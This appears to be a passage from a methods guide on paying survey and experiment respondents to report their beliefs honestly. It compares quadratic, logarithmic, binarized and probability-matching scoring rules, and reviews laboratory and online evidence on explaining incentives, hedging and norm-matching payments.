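When her answer is above 50 percent, she is richer if the person gave, so an extra dollar is worth less to her in that case. The last fraction is therefore below 1, which lowers her answer. If each doubling of her payment is worth the same to her (logarithmic utility), her best answer is about 62 percent when she believes the chance is 70 percent. Below 50 percent the effect reverses, so she reports 38 percent when she believes 30.

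Keeping the stakes small does not change the answer of the respondent just described, who says 62 whether the maximum is $1 or $100. The suggestion is an old one, based on the theory that people hardly mind risking pennies, and Schlag and colleagues report that Armantier and Treich did find smaller distortions with lower payments. But lower payments also give people less reason to think about the question, and researchers usually offer money to encourage that thought.

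Another approach is to measure the distortion and correct for it. Theo Offerman and colleagues first asked people about dice, where the researchers knew the true odds, to learn what each person reports for a given probability. They could then infer that person's beliefs from later reports. The method requires extra questions, and it fails for people who report 50 for a range of probabilities, because a 50 could stand for any of them. Schlag and colleagues note that there were many such people.

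### Linear and logarithmic alternatives

Under a *linear* rule, which pays in proportion to the probability that the respondent gave to whatever happened, exaggerating can earn more on average than telling the truth. With a $10 maximum and a belief of 70 percent, stating *r* would earn an average of $3 + $4*r*. The best answer is then 100 percent, which earns $7.00, while the truth earns $5.80. The rule penalises the absolute error instead of the squared error, so it elicits the median, which is 0 or 1 for an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. But a respondent with logarithmic utility would tell the truth under it. Whether a money payment rewards honesty can therefore depend entirely on the respondent's attitude to risk, which the researcher can't see.

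People may take a while to exploit a linear rule. Healy cites an experiment by Nelson and Bessler in which answers under a linear rule at first matched those under a rule that rewards truthful answers, then diverged in later periods. The risk may be modest when inexperienced respondents answer a single question, but the researcher gains nothing by taking it.

The *logarithmic scoring rule* rewards people for reporting the probability they believe. It pays a fixed amount plus a positive multiple of the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If someone believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r*, the part of their average payment that depends on the report is proportional to *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope with respect to *r* is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only at the maximum, where *r* = *p*.

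The logarithmic and quadratic rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Under the quadratic rule, saying 99 percent when you believe 90 costs about a fifth as much as saying 50 when you believe 70. Under the logarithmic rule, it costs about 1.8 times as much. That might suit a researcher who studies rare behaviour and cares about the difference between 1 percent and 10 percent. But the logarithmic penalty has no limit, and a respondent who types 0 for something that then happens owes an infinite amount. The researcher therefore has to cap the loss, and Schlag and colleagues point out that the capped rule no longer strictly rewards the truth. In a task where many people type 0 or 100 without much thought, the cap would often apply. The logarithmic rule also doesn't prevent dislike of risk from distorting people's answers.

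Both rules extend to more than two outcomes. Suppose the respondent states probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent that a randomly drawn person gave nothing, $1 to $5, or $6 to $10. The quadratic rule adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes and deducts half the total, so she receives 87 percent of the maximum if the person gave nothing, 57 percent if the person gave $1 to $5, and 37 percent if the person gave $6 to $10. Under the logarithmic rule, her payment would depend only on the probability she assigned to the band that occurred. Healy suggests a simpler scheme, in which the researcher picks one band at random and bases the payment only on her probability for that band.

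### The binarized rule

If people dislike payments that vary, a researcher can fix the prize and make the chance of winning it depend on accuracy. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, named this method and gave a general proof of it, though they trace the idea of paying in lottery tickets to earlier work. For the charity question, it works as follows.

1. The respondent states the probability that a randomly drawn person gave.
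2. The researcher checks whether the person gave and calculates the squared error, which lies between 0 and 1.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The respondent wins a fixed prize, say $10, if her squared error is smaller than the number drawn. Otherwise she gets nothing.

Her chance of winning is therefore 1 minus the squared error. If she states 70 percent, her chance is 91 percent if the person gave and 51 percent if not. Given her belief that the person gave with 70 percent probability, her overall chance is 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51 = 79 percent. If she states 50 percent, her chance is 75 percent either way.

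These are the same figures as in the quadratic rule's table, but no answer is safe any more because each one leads to either $10 or nothing. A cautious person and a gambler both prefer a 79 percent chance of $10 to a 75 percent chance, so both should report 70.

The rule also works for other summaries of a respondent's beliefs. If the researcher uses the absolute error in a predicted count instead of the squared error, the respondent does best by reporting her median. The random number's range has to extend at least as high as the largest possible error, or the rule will treat some large errors the same as even larger ones.

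The rule works without any assumption about attitudes to risk, but the respondent still has to combine the two chances, 91 percent and 51 percent, into one overall chance and care only about that. Healy calls this *subjective-objective reduction*, because it merges her own uncertainty about the person with the known odds of the computer's draw. He says the experimental evidence is mostly against people treating lotteries this way, with scoring rules as an exception. Hossain and Okui show that the rule can also work for people who weight probabilities wrongly but consistently, provided that missing the prize doesn't feel like a gain. They therefore recommend paying nothing to people who miss it.

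The respondent must also have no other financial stake in the outcome. Someone who earns a commission on every gift may prefer a prize that pays out when people don't give. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no payment rule can reveal the probability a person assigns to the outcome in that situation unless the researcher fully knows her attitude to risk.

### Testing the binarized rule against the quadratic one

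Hossain and Okui tested the two rules on 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. A computer showed each student how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and the student stated the chance that a ball drawn at random would be a certain colour. The researchers could then compare each report with a probability the student already knew. After ten practice rounds, students answered one question under each rule, in random order. The quadratic rule paid 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. The binarized rule either added 600 yen or took away 200, and a truthful student could expect to earn the same under both rules.

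The average squared distance from the true probability was 170 under the quadratic rule and 106 under the binarized rule. The square roots of these averages give typical errors of about 13 and 10 percentage points, a difference of less than 3 points. The working paper describes the reports under the binarized rule as 8 points closer, but 8 is the square root of the difference between the two averages. Students who disliked risk more gave answers closer to 50 under the quadratic rule, but this pattern did not appear under the binarized rule.

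The binarized rule improved reports more at low probabilities than at high ones. According to the researchers' regression lines, students facing a 10 percent chance reported 17 percent on average under the quadratic rule and 12 percent under the binarized one. At 90 percent, the averages were 84 and 85. Dislike of risk should shift reports toward 50 percent by the same amount at both ends, so something else probably affected them too.

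In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong saw ten analysts' forecasts of an invented company's earnings and estimated the true figure. Beliefs about this figure should be symmetric around their mean, and theory predicts that even people who dislike risk will then report the mean under a squared penalty. The two rules produced almost identical accuracy over about 2,400 answers. Across the two experiments, the binarized rule therefore helped only where dislike of risk should distort answers.

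The urn experiment has two weaknesses. Each student saw both rules, which may have hinted at the study's purpose, and the analysis left out 30 of the 306 answers as missing or abnormal. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) reports that the published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), excluded some answers because they were far from the truth, so the errors of 10 and 13 points understate how badly people did.

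Erkal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 120 participants in Melbourne. They compared people who had seen only one rule and excluded nobody's answers. Among participants who disliked risk, the average error was 15 points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized rule when the true chance was not 50 percent. Among risk-neutral participants, the errors were 10 and 12 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the quadratic rule distorts the answers of people who dislike risk and that the binarized rule reduces the distortion.

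The binarized rule reduces the pull towards 50 but does not remove it. The true probabilities in those questions were 32.5 points from 50 on average. Cautious participants' answers were 19 points away under the quadratic rule and 25 under the binarized rule. Danz and colleagues found that people misreport when they see the binarized rule's incentives in detail, which suggests that confusion may account for part of the remaining gap.

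Both experiments used urns whose contents participants could see. This makes it possible to measure misreporting, but participants didn't have to form beliefs about other people. A rule that improves reports by a few points in this setting could matter much less when respondents' beliefs are 20 points from the truth.

### Probability matching

A respondent can also reveal a probability by choosing between a bet that pays $10 if the randomly drawn person gave and a lottery that pays $10 with a stated chance. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the person gave, she should choose the bet when the lottery's chance is 60 percent and the lottery when its chance is 80 percent.

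Under *probability matching*, the predictor states the chance of winning at which she would switch from a bet on the person to a lottery. A computer then draws a number from 0 to 100. If the number is higher than her answer, she plays a lottery with that number as the percentage chance of winning. If not, she keeps the bet.

Lying can only hurt her. Suppose she believes 70 but says 50, and the computer draws 60. She plays a 60 percent lottery when she could have kept a bet she thinks has a 70 percent chance of winning. If she says 90 and the computer draws 80, she keeps the 70 percent bet and misses an 80 percent lottery. Any draw between her answer and her true belief causes the same kind of loss, and any draw outside that range gives the same result as telling the truth. As with the binarized rule, the prize is fixed, so dislike of risk gives her no reason to misstate her belief.

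A researcher can also show the respondent the whole set of choices in a list. Each of the 100 rows pairs the same bet on the person with a lottery, and the lottery's chance of winning rises from 1 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the last. She chooses one option in every row, or types in the point at which she would switch to the lottery, and the researcher pays her based on her choice in one randomly picked row.

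Healy shows that in this form the respondent no longer has to merge different kinds of chance into one number. She only has to prefer getting the better option in each row. He proves that anyone who meets the binarized rule's requirement also meets this one, but the reverse doesn't hold, and he regards the list as superior for that reason.

One remaining assumption is that the respondent treats a bet on a stranger's generosity like a lottery with the same chance of winning. Someone who distrusts unknown odds might prefer a lottery with a 60 percent chance of winning to a bet she thinks has a 70 percent chance, and her answer would then be too low. A researcher could detect this by also asking for the chance that the stranger did not give. If the two answers add up to less than 100 percent, distrust of unknown odds is a likely reason.

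The rule that needs weaker assumptions also gives respondents less incentive to tell the truth. If a respondent believes *p* and states *r*, her chance of winning is ½(1 + *p*²) − ½(*r* − *p*)². If she believes 70 percent, she wins 74.5 percent of the time by stating 70 and 72.5 percent of the time by stating 50. The loss is 2 percentage points, compared with 4 under the binarized rule. The researcher would have to double the prize for a false answer to cost her as much on average.

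### Matching the rule to the purpose

A fixed prize for a correct or nearly correct count can give respondents a stronger incentive to choose their best answer than a payment based on squared error with the same maximum. In the example with 10 people, a $10 prize for being within 1 is worth $7.50 on average to a respondent who answers 3 and $5.50 if she answers 2. If the researcher instead pays $10 minus 10 cents times the squared error, so that the worst possible answer earns nothing, moving from the best answer to 2 lowers her average payment by about 23 cents. With a fixed prize, her best answer also doesn't depend on her attitude to risk, because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

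Such a prize suits a researcher who mainly wants to know whether people can predict a group's behaviour, provided she treats the answers as modes or close to modes. If her theory depends on expected behaviour, she has a reason to use a more complicated rule. She could ask for the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group behaved a certain way and pay by probability matching. Or she could ask what share of the group behaved that way and pay in chances of winning a prize, reducing those chances by the square of the prediction error.

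She should also consider whether the more elaborate rule will produce better answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon of the binarized rule, probability matching and unpaid answers, and reports that a rule's theoretical advantages don't always lead to better data. The difficulty ratings below follow Charness and colleagues, who place every scoring rule in their most complex group.

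| Rule | What it elicits | What it assumes about the respondent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match prize | Mode | Wants the best chance of the prize | Simpler |
| Near-match prize | Centre of the likeliest band, near the mode | Wants the best chance of the prize | Simpler |
| Penalty proportional to the error | Median | Maximises expected money | Very complex |
| Squared penalty | Mean | Maximises expected money, or has a symmetric belief | Very complex |
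| Quadratic rule | Probability | Maximises expected money | Very complex |
| Logarithmic rule | Probability | Maximises expected money; losses need a cap | Very complex |
| Binarized rule | Probability, mean or median, depending on the penalty | Merges all chances into one; any attitude to risk | Very complex |
| Probability matching | Probability | Takes the better option in each row; treats the bet like a lottery | More complex; easiest as a list |

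## Explaining the payment and running the task

After picking a payment rule, the researcher has to decide how much of it to explain. A reward can encourage honesty only if people know what earns it, but explaining the details can also make their answers less honest, as happened with the binarized rule.

### Students who already knew the odds

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked students in Pittsburgh to report probabilities that were already on their screens. The screen showed a red urn and a blue urn, and gave the chance that a random draw would pick the red one, such as 8 in 10. The student then moved a slider to report how likely it was that the draw had picked red. Each student did this in ten rounds, with true chances of 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent, and could win $8 under the binarized rule.

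The researchers told every student that the most accurate guess gave the largest chance of winning. The other information students received about the payment varied by group, with about 60 people in each group.

| What students learned about the payment | Wrong reports, all questions | Wrong reports when the true chance was not 50% | of which towards 50% | of which towards the nearer end of the scale |
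|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the prize draw worked, plus the chances of winning for each answer | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined those chances | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| How the prize draw worked, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Only that accuracy gave the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 | 10.8 |

The last two columns are percentages of all reports in which the true chance was not 50 percent. The few errors not counted in those columns were on the opposite side of 50 from the true chance. Most wrong reports were not slips of the hand, since those in the top group missed by 17 points on average. Half of the students in the bottom group got all ten questions right, compared with 15 percent in the top group.

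Confusion about the question can't explain the gap, because the bottom group answered the same questions. When the true chance wasn't 50 percent, Danz and colleagues attribute about 38 percent of the top group's errors to the task itself, 25 percent to the difficulty of combining two chances into one, and 37 percent to something else about the incentives. The split is rough, because the calculator's effect was only borderline significant.

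The chances of winning shown on the screen may have tempted students to misreport. Suppose a student knows that the chance of red is 80 percent. If she reports 80, the screen shows a 96 percent chance of winning if the urn is red and 36 percent if it is blue. If she moves the slider to 70, the figures become 91 and 51. This lowers her overall chance from 84 to 83 percent, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it can look attractive because she gives up only 5 points to gain 15. At 50 she has a 75 percent chance whichever urn it is, and several students wrote afterwards that they had stayed there for that reason. Students who avoided risk in separate gambles were no more likely to misreport.

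Another group started without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. Their error rate rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. Leaving the figures out of the instructions therefore achieves little if participants learn them from the feedback.

Students' reports also leaned towards the centre when they had to work out the answer, which is a more natural test of belief elicitation than reading a number off a screen. After each first report, they saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and updated their answers. When the correct answer was well away from both 50 and the ends of the scale, 11.6 percent of the reports in the top group were exactly 50, compared with 2.9 percent in the bottom group.

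This pull can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund in which people add numbers for a fixed rate per answer or enter a tournament. Afterwards, participants estimated their chance of having ranked first in a group of four. Among those who saw no payment figures, men put their chance 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well, much as in the original study. Among those who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. A researcher with only the second set of answers would have concluded that men and women were equally confident. The samples were small, with 74 and 68 people, but the gap was smaller among those who saw the figures, as we would expect from the urn results. If a quarter of all respondents move their answers to 50, a true difference of 20 points between two groups shrinks to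 15.

### Choosing among the bare payoffs

To test whether people dislike the payoffs themselves, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people a choice among 11 pairs of lottery tickets, without mentioning beliefs. One pair gave a 96 percent chance of $8 if the red ticket counted and a 36 percent chance if the blue one did. Participants knew that the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting, or 30 percent in a second version. In theory, they should have chosen the pair that a truthful report would have earned them.

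Most people did not choose the best pair. In the 20 percent version, 51 percent chose a pair with more even chances than the best one, and 20 percent erred in the other direction. In the 30 percent version, the figures were 38 and 19 percent. Nobody had told these participants which choice was best, so their errors were more varied than those of the students with the slider. They also lost little by choosing the neighbouring pair, which lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents. The result is therefore good evidence that the binarized rule's payoffs alone don't lead people to the truthful choice, but weaker evidence that people have a stable preference for even chances.

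Danz and colleagues turn these findings into two tests for any payment rule. First, telling people about the incentives should make truthful reports more common. Second, most people who see only the payoffs should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized rule fails both tests. The older quadratic rule fails the first, because 39 percent of reports were wrong among people who saw its payments, compared with 26 percent among people who didn't. Danz and colleagues did not test probability matching or a fixed prize for a correct guess.

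Niklas Lehmann (2025) registered a replication that used the UK National Lottery. The draw takes 6 numbers from 59, so anyone can calculate the odds. Participants were to make five predictions, with or without details of the payment, and then choose among bare payoffs. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference. The registry lists the study as complete with 8 participants, who could hardly be enough to confirm or overturn the original, and gives no results.

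### Paid and unpaid answers to questions with known odds

Every student in the Pittsburgh urn experiment could win $8, so the results can't show whether offering a prize works better than offering none. Burdea and Woon made that comparison with 470 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants judged events such as die rolls and were paid either a flat fee, under the binarized rule, or by probability matching. The researchers described both rules without much numerical detail because of the early Pittsburgh results.

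| | Flat fee | Binarized rule | Probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 59.5% | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Average error (percentage points) | 11.3 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| Average time for the whole study (seconds) | 703 | 907 | 880 |
| Difficulty of the instructions, as rated by participants (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Participants spent most of the extra three minutes reading the payment rule and answering a quiz about it. They also found probability matching harder than the binarized rule, the opposite of the ranking by Charness and colleagues, at least for short instructions of this kind.

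Accuracy depended far more on who was answering than on the payment rule. Burdea and Woon estimate that attentive college graduates with good number skills gave the exact answer 87 percent of the time under the flat fee, compared with about 45 percent for otherwise similar people with weak number skills. Among attentive people with good number skills, the binarized rule raised the share of exact answers by about 10 percentage points for those without a degree and lowered it by about 6 for graduates. The difference between these two effects is statistically clear, but neither effect is clear on its own.

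Payment did worse in a later online comparison. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) report in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* that the binarized rule led to larger errors than unpaid answers, and that probability matching also reduced accuracy, though by less. Skill at reasoning about probabilities helped people under probability matching but not under the binarized rule. Both paid methods took more time and effort.

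In the laboratory, Burfurd and Wilkening (2021) found no difference in average accuracy between probability matching and unpaid answers, according to Burdea and Woon. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking gave better answers, but ability did not change how the two methods compared.

Despite these results, payment may still help people predict others' behaviour. When the odds are known, respondents have little to think about and nothing to hide, so a payment rule can make their answers less accurate but has little room to improve them. Burdea and Woon's participants also judged whether other people would get quiz questions right, without being shown the odds. The binarized rule made these estimates about 9 percentage points more likely to fall on the correct side of 50 percent than the flat fee did.

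### Checking that respondents understand

In an earlier laboratory study by Burfurd and Wilkening (2018), answers were significantly less accurate without a quiz, and far more of them fell at the ends of the scale. The study, *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, compared ways of running probability matching, the method named in its title. Three common formats were about equally accurate, though one was much faster. Moving the instructions and quiz from paper to a computer made no difference.

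This need not contradict the Pittsburgh finding that people do better when they know less, because the payment rules and the kind of knowledge differ. A quiz on probability matching can correct someone who thinks that a higher answer means a higher payment. A display of winning chances under the binarized rule gives someone who already understands the question a reason to doubt the honest answer.

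Researchers who run the task online should expect many people to need the help. Burdea and Woon asked five questions just about the answer scale, such as what a belief of 50 means, and allowed two attempts at each. A third of participants failed at least one question twice. Twelve percent also missed an instruction in the middle of a survey item that told them which answers to tick.

For the charity example, a useful quiz would cover the reference group, the behaviour and the units. Respondents could say whether "40" means 40 of the 100 people or 40 dollars, and whether an estimate of 46 would win if 40 people gave (it would not, because only estimates within 5 win). They don't need to prove that honesty is their best strategy.

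### Answers that follow the number of options

Even well-instructed respondents may drift towards the default that a question's design suggests. Zihlmann assumes that this default gives every option on the form an equal chance, and that people report a mixture of it and what they believe:

reported probability = (1 − *α*) × belief + *α* × default

The weight *α* is zero for someone who ignores the default and 1 for someone who reports nothing else.

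To test this, Zihlmann asked some people how likely they were to rank first or not first in a group of four, and asked others for the probability of each of the four ranks. The average stated chance of ranking first was 38 percent with two options and 22 percent with four. Since one person in four ranks first, only the people given two options look overconfident. Both sets of people had the same incentives, and Zihlmann followed the advice from Pittsburgh to leave out the numerical details.

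The same shift appeared outside the laboratory. Bettors gave a team an average 38 percent chance of winning in the version with the lower default and 46 percent in the version with the higher default. In a German central bank survey, the average probability that inflation would be between −2 and 2 percent rose from 6 to 9 percent.

Zihlmann estimates the underlying belief from the gap between versions. In the ranking task, moving the default from 25 to 50 percent moved the answers by 16 points, so *α*, the weight on the default, is 16/25, or 0.64. If the answer of 38 percent is 0.36 times the belief plus 0.64 times 50, the belief is about 17 percent. On this reading, people were underconfident, as Zihlmann also concludes.

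The two versions give the same corrected average, but this isn't evidence for the method, because the formula sets *α* to make them agree. The correction also assumes that the form changes only what people report, but listing four ranks might remind them of the ways to lose and so change what they believe. The corrected answers predicted real outcomes, and people's own choices, more accurately than the raw ones did, which is better evidence for the method.

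The same problem can affect the charity question. If a respondent chooses between "gave" and "did not give", the default chance that a random person gave is 50 percent. If she divides 100 percent among "nothing", "$1 to $5" and "$6 to $10", two of the three options involve giving, so the default rises to 67 percent. Someone who believes 40 percent and puts a weight of 0.3 on the default would report 43 percent on the first form and 48 percent on the second. A researcher who can't choose between the forms can assign them to respondents at random and compare the averages.

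### Paying without explaining

If the payment figures cause the wrong reports, the researcher could leave the figures out and say only that there is a prize and that accuracy gives the best chance of winning it. The group given these instructions in the Pittsburgh experiment made the fewest wrong reports. The students did not seem to mind. They could ask for the full payment details at the end, and only one of the 60 did.

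Danz and colleagues are uneasy about recommending this, and call a fully "black-box mechanism" jarring. Economists pay for answers so that they don't have to rely on people's goodwill. A respondent who can't see how her answer affects her pay will be honest only if she believes the researcher's assurance or would have been honest anyway. The Pittsburgh experiment had no group without a prize, so it can't separate these explanations. The respondents a researcher most wants to keep honest may also trust her least. A committed partisan who suspects that the survey is meant to embarrass his party has little reason to believe the researcher's instructions about how to win.

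An assurance that people can treat each task separately also has to be true. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* points out that it is true only if the belief question gives people no reason to change their other choices.

Respondents need to trust the researcher even with full disclosure. Few can check a proof about squared errors, and none can see whether the computer draws its numbers fairly. The third row of the Pittsburgh table shows a compromise, in which students were told that the computer would draw two random numbers. If the urn was red, they won when their answer was above the smaller number, and if it was blue, they won when their answer was below the larger one. This is the binarized rule without the formula, and respondents can work out the chances from it if they want to. Error rates stayed close to those of the group that knew almost nothing, probably because few students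 worked out the chances. Describing the procedure this way still helps keep the researcher honest, because respondents can examine the rule, even if it does little for the incentives.

A simpler rule, such as "You earn $5 if your estimate is within 5 of the true number", avoids most of the dilemma. It takes one sentence to explain, and respondents can see why a better estimate helps them. Danz and colleagues suggest prizes like this, or asking only whether a belief is above some threshold, when a study doesn't need an exact probability. They note that Niederle and Vesterlund originally paid $1 for a correct guess of one's rank, and got results similar to those of the group that saw no figures. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for simple prizes, because nobody varied how much people knew about the $1 prize.

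Explaining a fixed prize in full is the better choice when participants predict a count or a percentage. When they predict a probability under the binarized rule, the researcher should describe the draw, tell them truthfully that accuracy pays best, and offer the details on request, but leave out the running display of chances.

### How much is at stake

In *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, the Japanese step-count study, at most 24 of the 1,200 respondents in a sample could receive the 500-yen reward for an accurate prediction. The researchers could therefore pay at most 12,000 yen per sample (24 × 500), an average of 10 yen (about 7 US cents) per respondent.

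The average payment matters less than what a respondent gains by thinking harder. Among the local government officials, 27 percent, or about 326 people, predicted the step count to within 5 percent. With 24 rewards to share, each of these 326 had a 7 percent chance of being paid, so a correct prediction was worth about 37 yen on average. An official who could raise her chance of being right from 27 to 50 percent by thinking carefully would have gained about 8 yen on average. At the hourly rate Burdea and Woon's participants earned, 8 yen pays for less than 20 seconds' work.

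Respondents may not have seen it this way. They didn't know how many others would qualify, and the introduction mentioned a chance of earning up to several thousand yen across all the questions. People may respond more to the prize they read about than to its average value. No group was offered a larger prize, so the study can't show whether more money would have improved the predictions.

Laboratory stakes can be just as small. The prize in Pittsburgh was $8, but each student gave 30 answers and only 2 counted for payment. A student who knew the chance was 80 percent but reported 70 lost 8 cents if that answer counted, or about half a cent on average. Reporting 50 cost about 5 cents on average.

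Raising the prize helps if people aren't trying hard enough, but under the quadratic rule it can also change how they handle risk, a complication that a fixed prize avoids. Burdea and Woon cite Armantier and Treich (2013), who found that steeper incentives made answers less likely to bunch towards the centre, but only for people who become less cautious, relative to the sums involved, as those sums grow. Theory predicts the opposite for people who become relatively more cautious. This may be why Schlag and colleagues cite the same work as finding that lower payments reduced distortion.

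With a limited budget, a researcher can ask fewer questions and offer more money for each. She should also report how much respondents could expect to gain, since "we paid for accuracy" could mean a few yen or a day's wage. Large prizes have a drawback online, because they give respondents more reason to look up the answer.

### Hedging between two paid decisions

Paying people for two decisions about the same event is enough to make hedging attractive. Suppose a participant sends $10 to a partner. The researcher triples the money, and the partner either returns $20 or keeps everything. The participant thinks there is a 70 percent chance he will return the $20, and she can earn another $10 by correctly predicting what he does.

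| Her prediction | Total if he returns $20 | Total if he keeps everything | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| He returns it | $30 | $0 | $21 |
| He keeps it | $20 | $10 | $17 |

The honest prediction pays $4 more on average but leaves her with nothing if he keeps the money. A cautious person may well predict that he will keep it, to be sure of at least $10. The researcher would then record that she expected him to keep the money she sent, and might mistake her caution for extraordinary generosity.

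*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* cites Blanco and colleagues (2010), who found that in some problems, participants who earned money from both a game and a stated belief hedged, which distorted the move, the belief or both.

The usual remedy is to pay for only one of the two decisions, chosen at random. If a coin toss decides, the participant has a 35 percent chance of $20 whatever she predicts. The honest prediction adds a 35 percent chance of $10, compared with 15 percent for the false one. The honest prediction is therefore better for anyone who prefers more money to less, because the two payments can never offset each other. The researcher has to double the prizes to keep the average stakes the same.

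Paying for one randomly chosen task doesn't help if the participant's own move makes the prediction easier. Suppose she is 60 percent sure that her partner will return the $20. Sending her $10 is worth $12 on average, so she should send it if she cares only about average earnings. Now the researcher adds a $10 prize for correctly predicting whether any money will come back, and pays for either the sending decision or the prediction, with equal probability. If she sends the money and predicts honestly, she can expect half of $12 plus half of $6, or $9. If she keeps it, nothing can come back, so her prediction is certain to be right and she earns $10 either way. The prize therefore gives her a reason to keep the money.

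The researcher can avoid this by asking what the partner would do if he received the money, and checking the answer against a decision the partner made in advance. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* describes experiments that similarly ask about the response to every move a participant could have made. Keeping the prediction task secret until after the choice works only once, and the paper describes it as misleading if the design depends on people believing they can treat the choice on its own. Even with secrecy, a cautious participant can still hedge with her prediction.

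The cleanest solution is to use respondents who took no part in the game, because they have no other earnings to protect and no move that could make their prediction safer. If only participants are available, they can predict the behaviour of people they didn't play with. In both cases the researcher should hold back all results until the last answer is in. Otherwise early winners may take more risks than early losers, and everyone learns how the payment works as they go.

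### Warning signs in the answers

A researcher can spot many of these problems in a pilot, before she has spent most of the budget.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers of exactly 50 | Little thought, or a retreat to the safe-looking answer | Remove payment figures from the screen; see whether the same people answer 50 every time |
| Many answers of 0 or 100 | Misunderstanding of the rule or the scale, or real certainty | Add a quiz; include a question whose answer is certain |
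| Very short times | Skipped instructions | Compare with the time that a careful reader needs |
| Repeated quiz errors | Instructions that are too hard, or inattention | Simplify the rule before blaming respondents |
| Averages close to an equal split among the options | Pull towards the default | Vary the number of options at random |
| Predictions that would pay off only if the respondent's own choice went badly | Hedging | Pay for one decision at random; compare with outsiders |

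Answers of 0 or 100 need particular care because they are sometimes right. When the balls in the Pittsburgh experiment showed for certain which urn was in use, 84.5 percent of reports were correctly 0 or 100. Burdea and Woon deliberately asked a question of this kind, about how likely a six-sided die was to show 6 or less. The correct answer is 100, and a respondent who answers 50 is not expressing doubt about the die.

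As a rough guide, participants in their study spent about 40 seconds on average reading either of the paid rules and 7 or 8 seconds on each judgement about other people's knowledge. Someone who clicks through the rule in 5 seconds has probably not read it, but a quick answer to a simple question is not suspicious.

Before the main study, the researcher should decide which of these signs will lead her to drop a respondent, and apply the same standard to paid and unpaid groups. A quiz about the payment rule can make the standard stricter for the paid group, because that group faces harder questions. If she drops everyone who fails, the paid respondents who remain will be more numerate, and payment will seem to have made people more accurate.

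## Paying for predictions of answers that cannot be checked

A researcher can pay for estimates of how many people gave because she has a recorded number to compare them with. No such record exists for whether a respondent really thinks that people ought to give, or for how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. Forecasts of distant events have an outcome, but it may arrive after everyone involved has died. Even a quick outcome may not help if the event is a disaster that prevents payment. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks an adviser for the chance that it will go bankrupt next quarter. If a bankrupt firm can't pay him, he does best by answering zero, because he is paid only if the firm survives.

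The usual solution is to pay respondents according to what other people answer, using those answers as the realised value. Under the quadratic rule, a respondent who wants to maximise her expected payment should report her belief whatever anyone else does. But when her pay depends on others' answers, honesty is at best an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else tells the truth.

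### Matching the most common answer

Researchers who study social norms often pay respondents for giving the same answer as most other people. Charness and colleagues trace the idea to Xiao and Houser (2005) and credit Krupka and Weber (2013) with popularizing it. In the charity example, this method could work as follows.

1. The respondent reads about someone who received $10 and kept it all.
2. She rates this choice on a four-point scale from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate".
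3. The researcher finds the most common rating among the other respondents.
4. The respondent earns $5 if her rating matches it.

Suppose she sees nothing wrong with keeping the money, so her own rating would be "very appropriate". She thinks there is a 2 percent chance that this will be the most common rating, and a 70 percent chance that "somewhat inappropriate" will be. She would earn 10 cents on average by giving her honest rating and $3.50 by giving "somewhat inappropriate", so she gives "somewhat inappropriate".

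The rule suits a researcher who wants to know what people think others approve of, but not one who wants personal opinions, because it pays for those only when a respondent expects her own view to be the usual one. Charness and colleagues give the example of paying people to match the average stated probability that God exists, which would lead both atheists and believers to move their answers towards 50 percent.

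The rule can also hide the fact that a norm rests on a mistake. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents see nothing wrong with keeping the money, but nearly all of them believe that most others disapprove. They will rate it "somewhat inappropriate", match each other and win. The researcher will measure the perceived norm correctly but won't discover that most people privately reject it. Bicchieri and Xiao's two-step method could show the gap between personal views and the perceived norm because it asks for personal views first, though it doesn't pay people to report them honestly.

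Rewarding people for matching answers also gives them a reason to withhold special knowledge. Lehmann describes a computer game in which two players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type just "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

The rule rewards any answer that people can agree on, whether or not it is true. If everyone picks the first option on the list, everyone earns the reward. Charness and colleagues think this may not matter much in practice, since the honest answer is a natural one to coordinate on. They would take tightly clustered answers as reassuring, but successful collusion would also produce tight clusters. Having respondents answer once, without contact or feedback, is a better safeguard.

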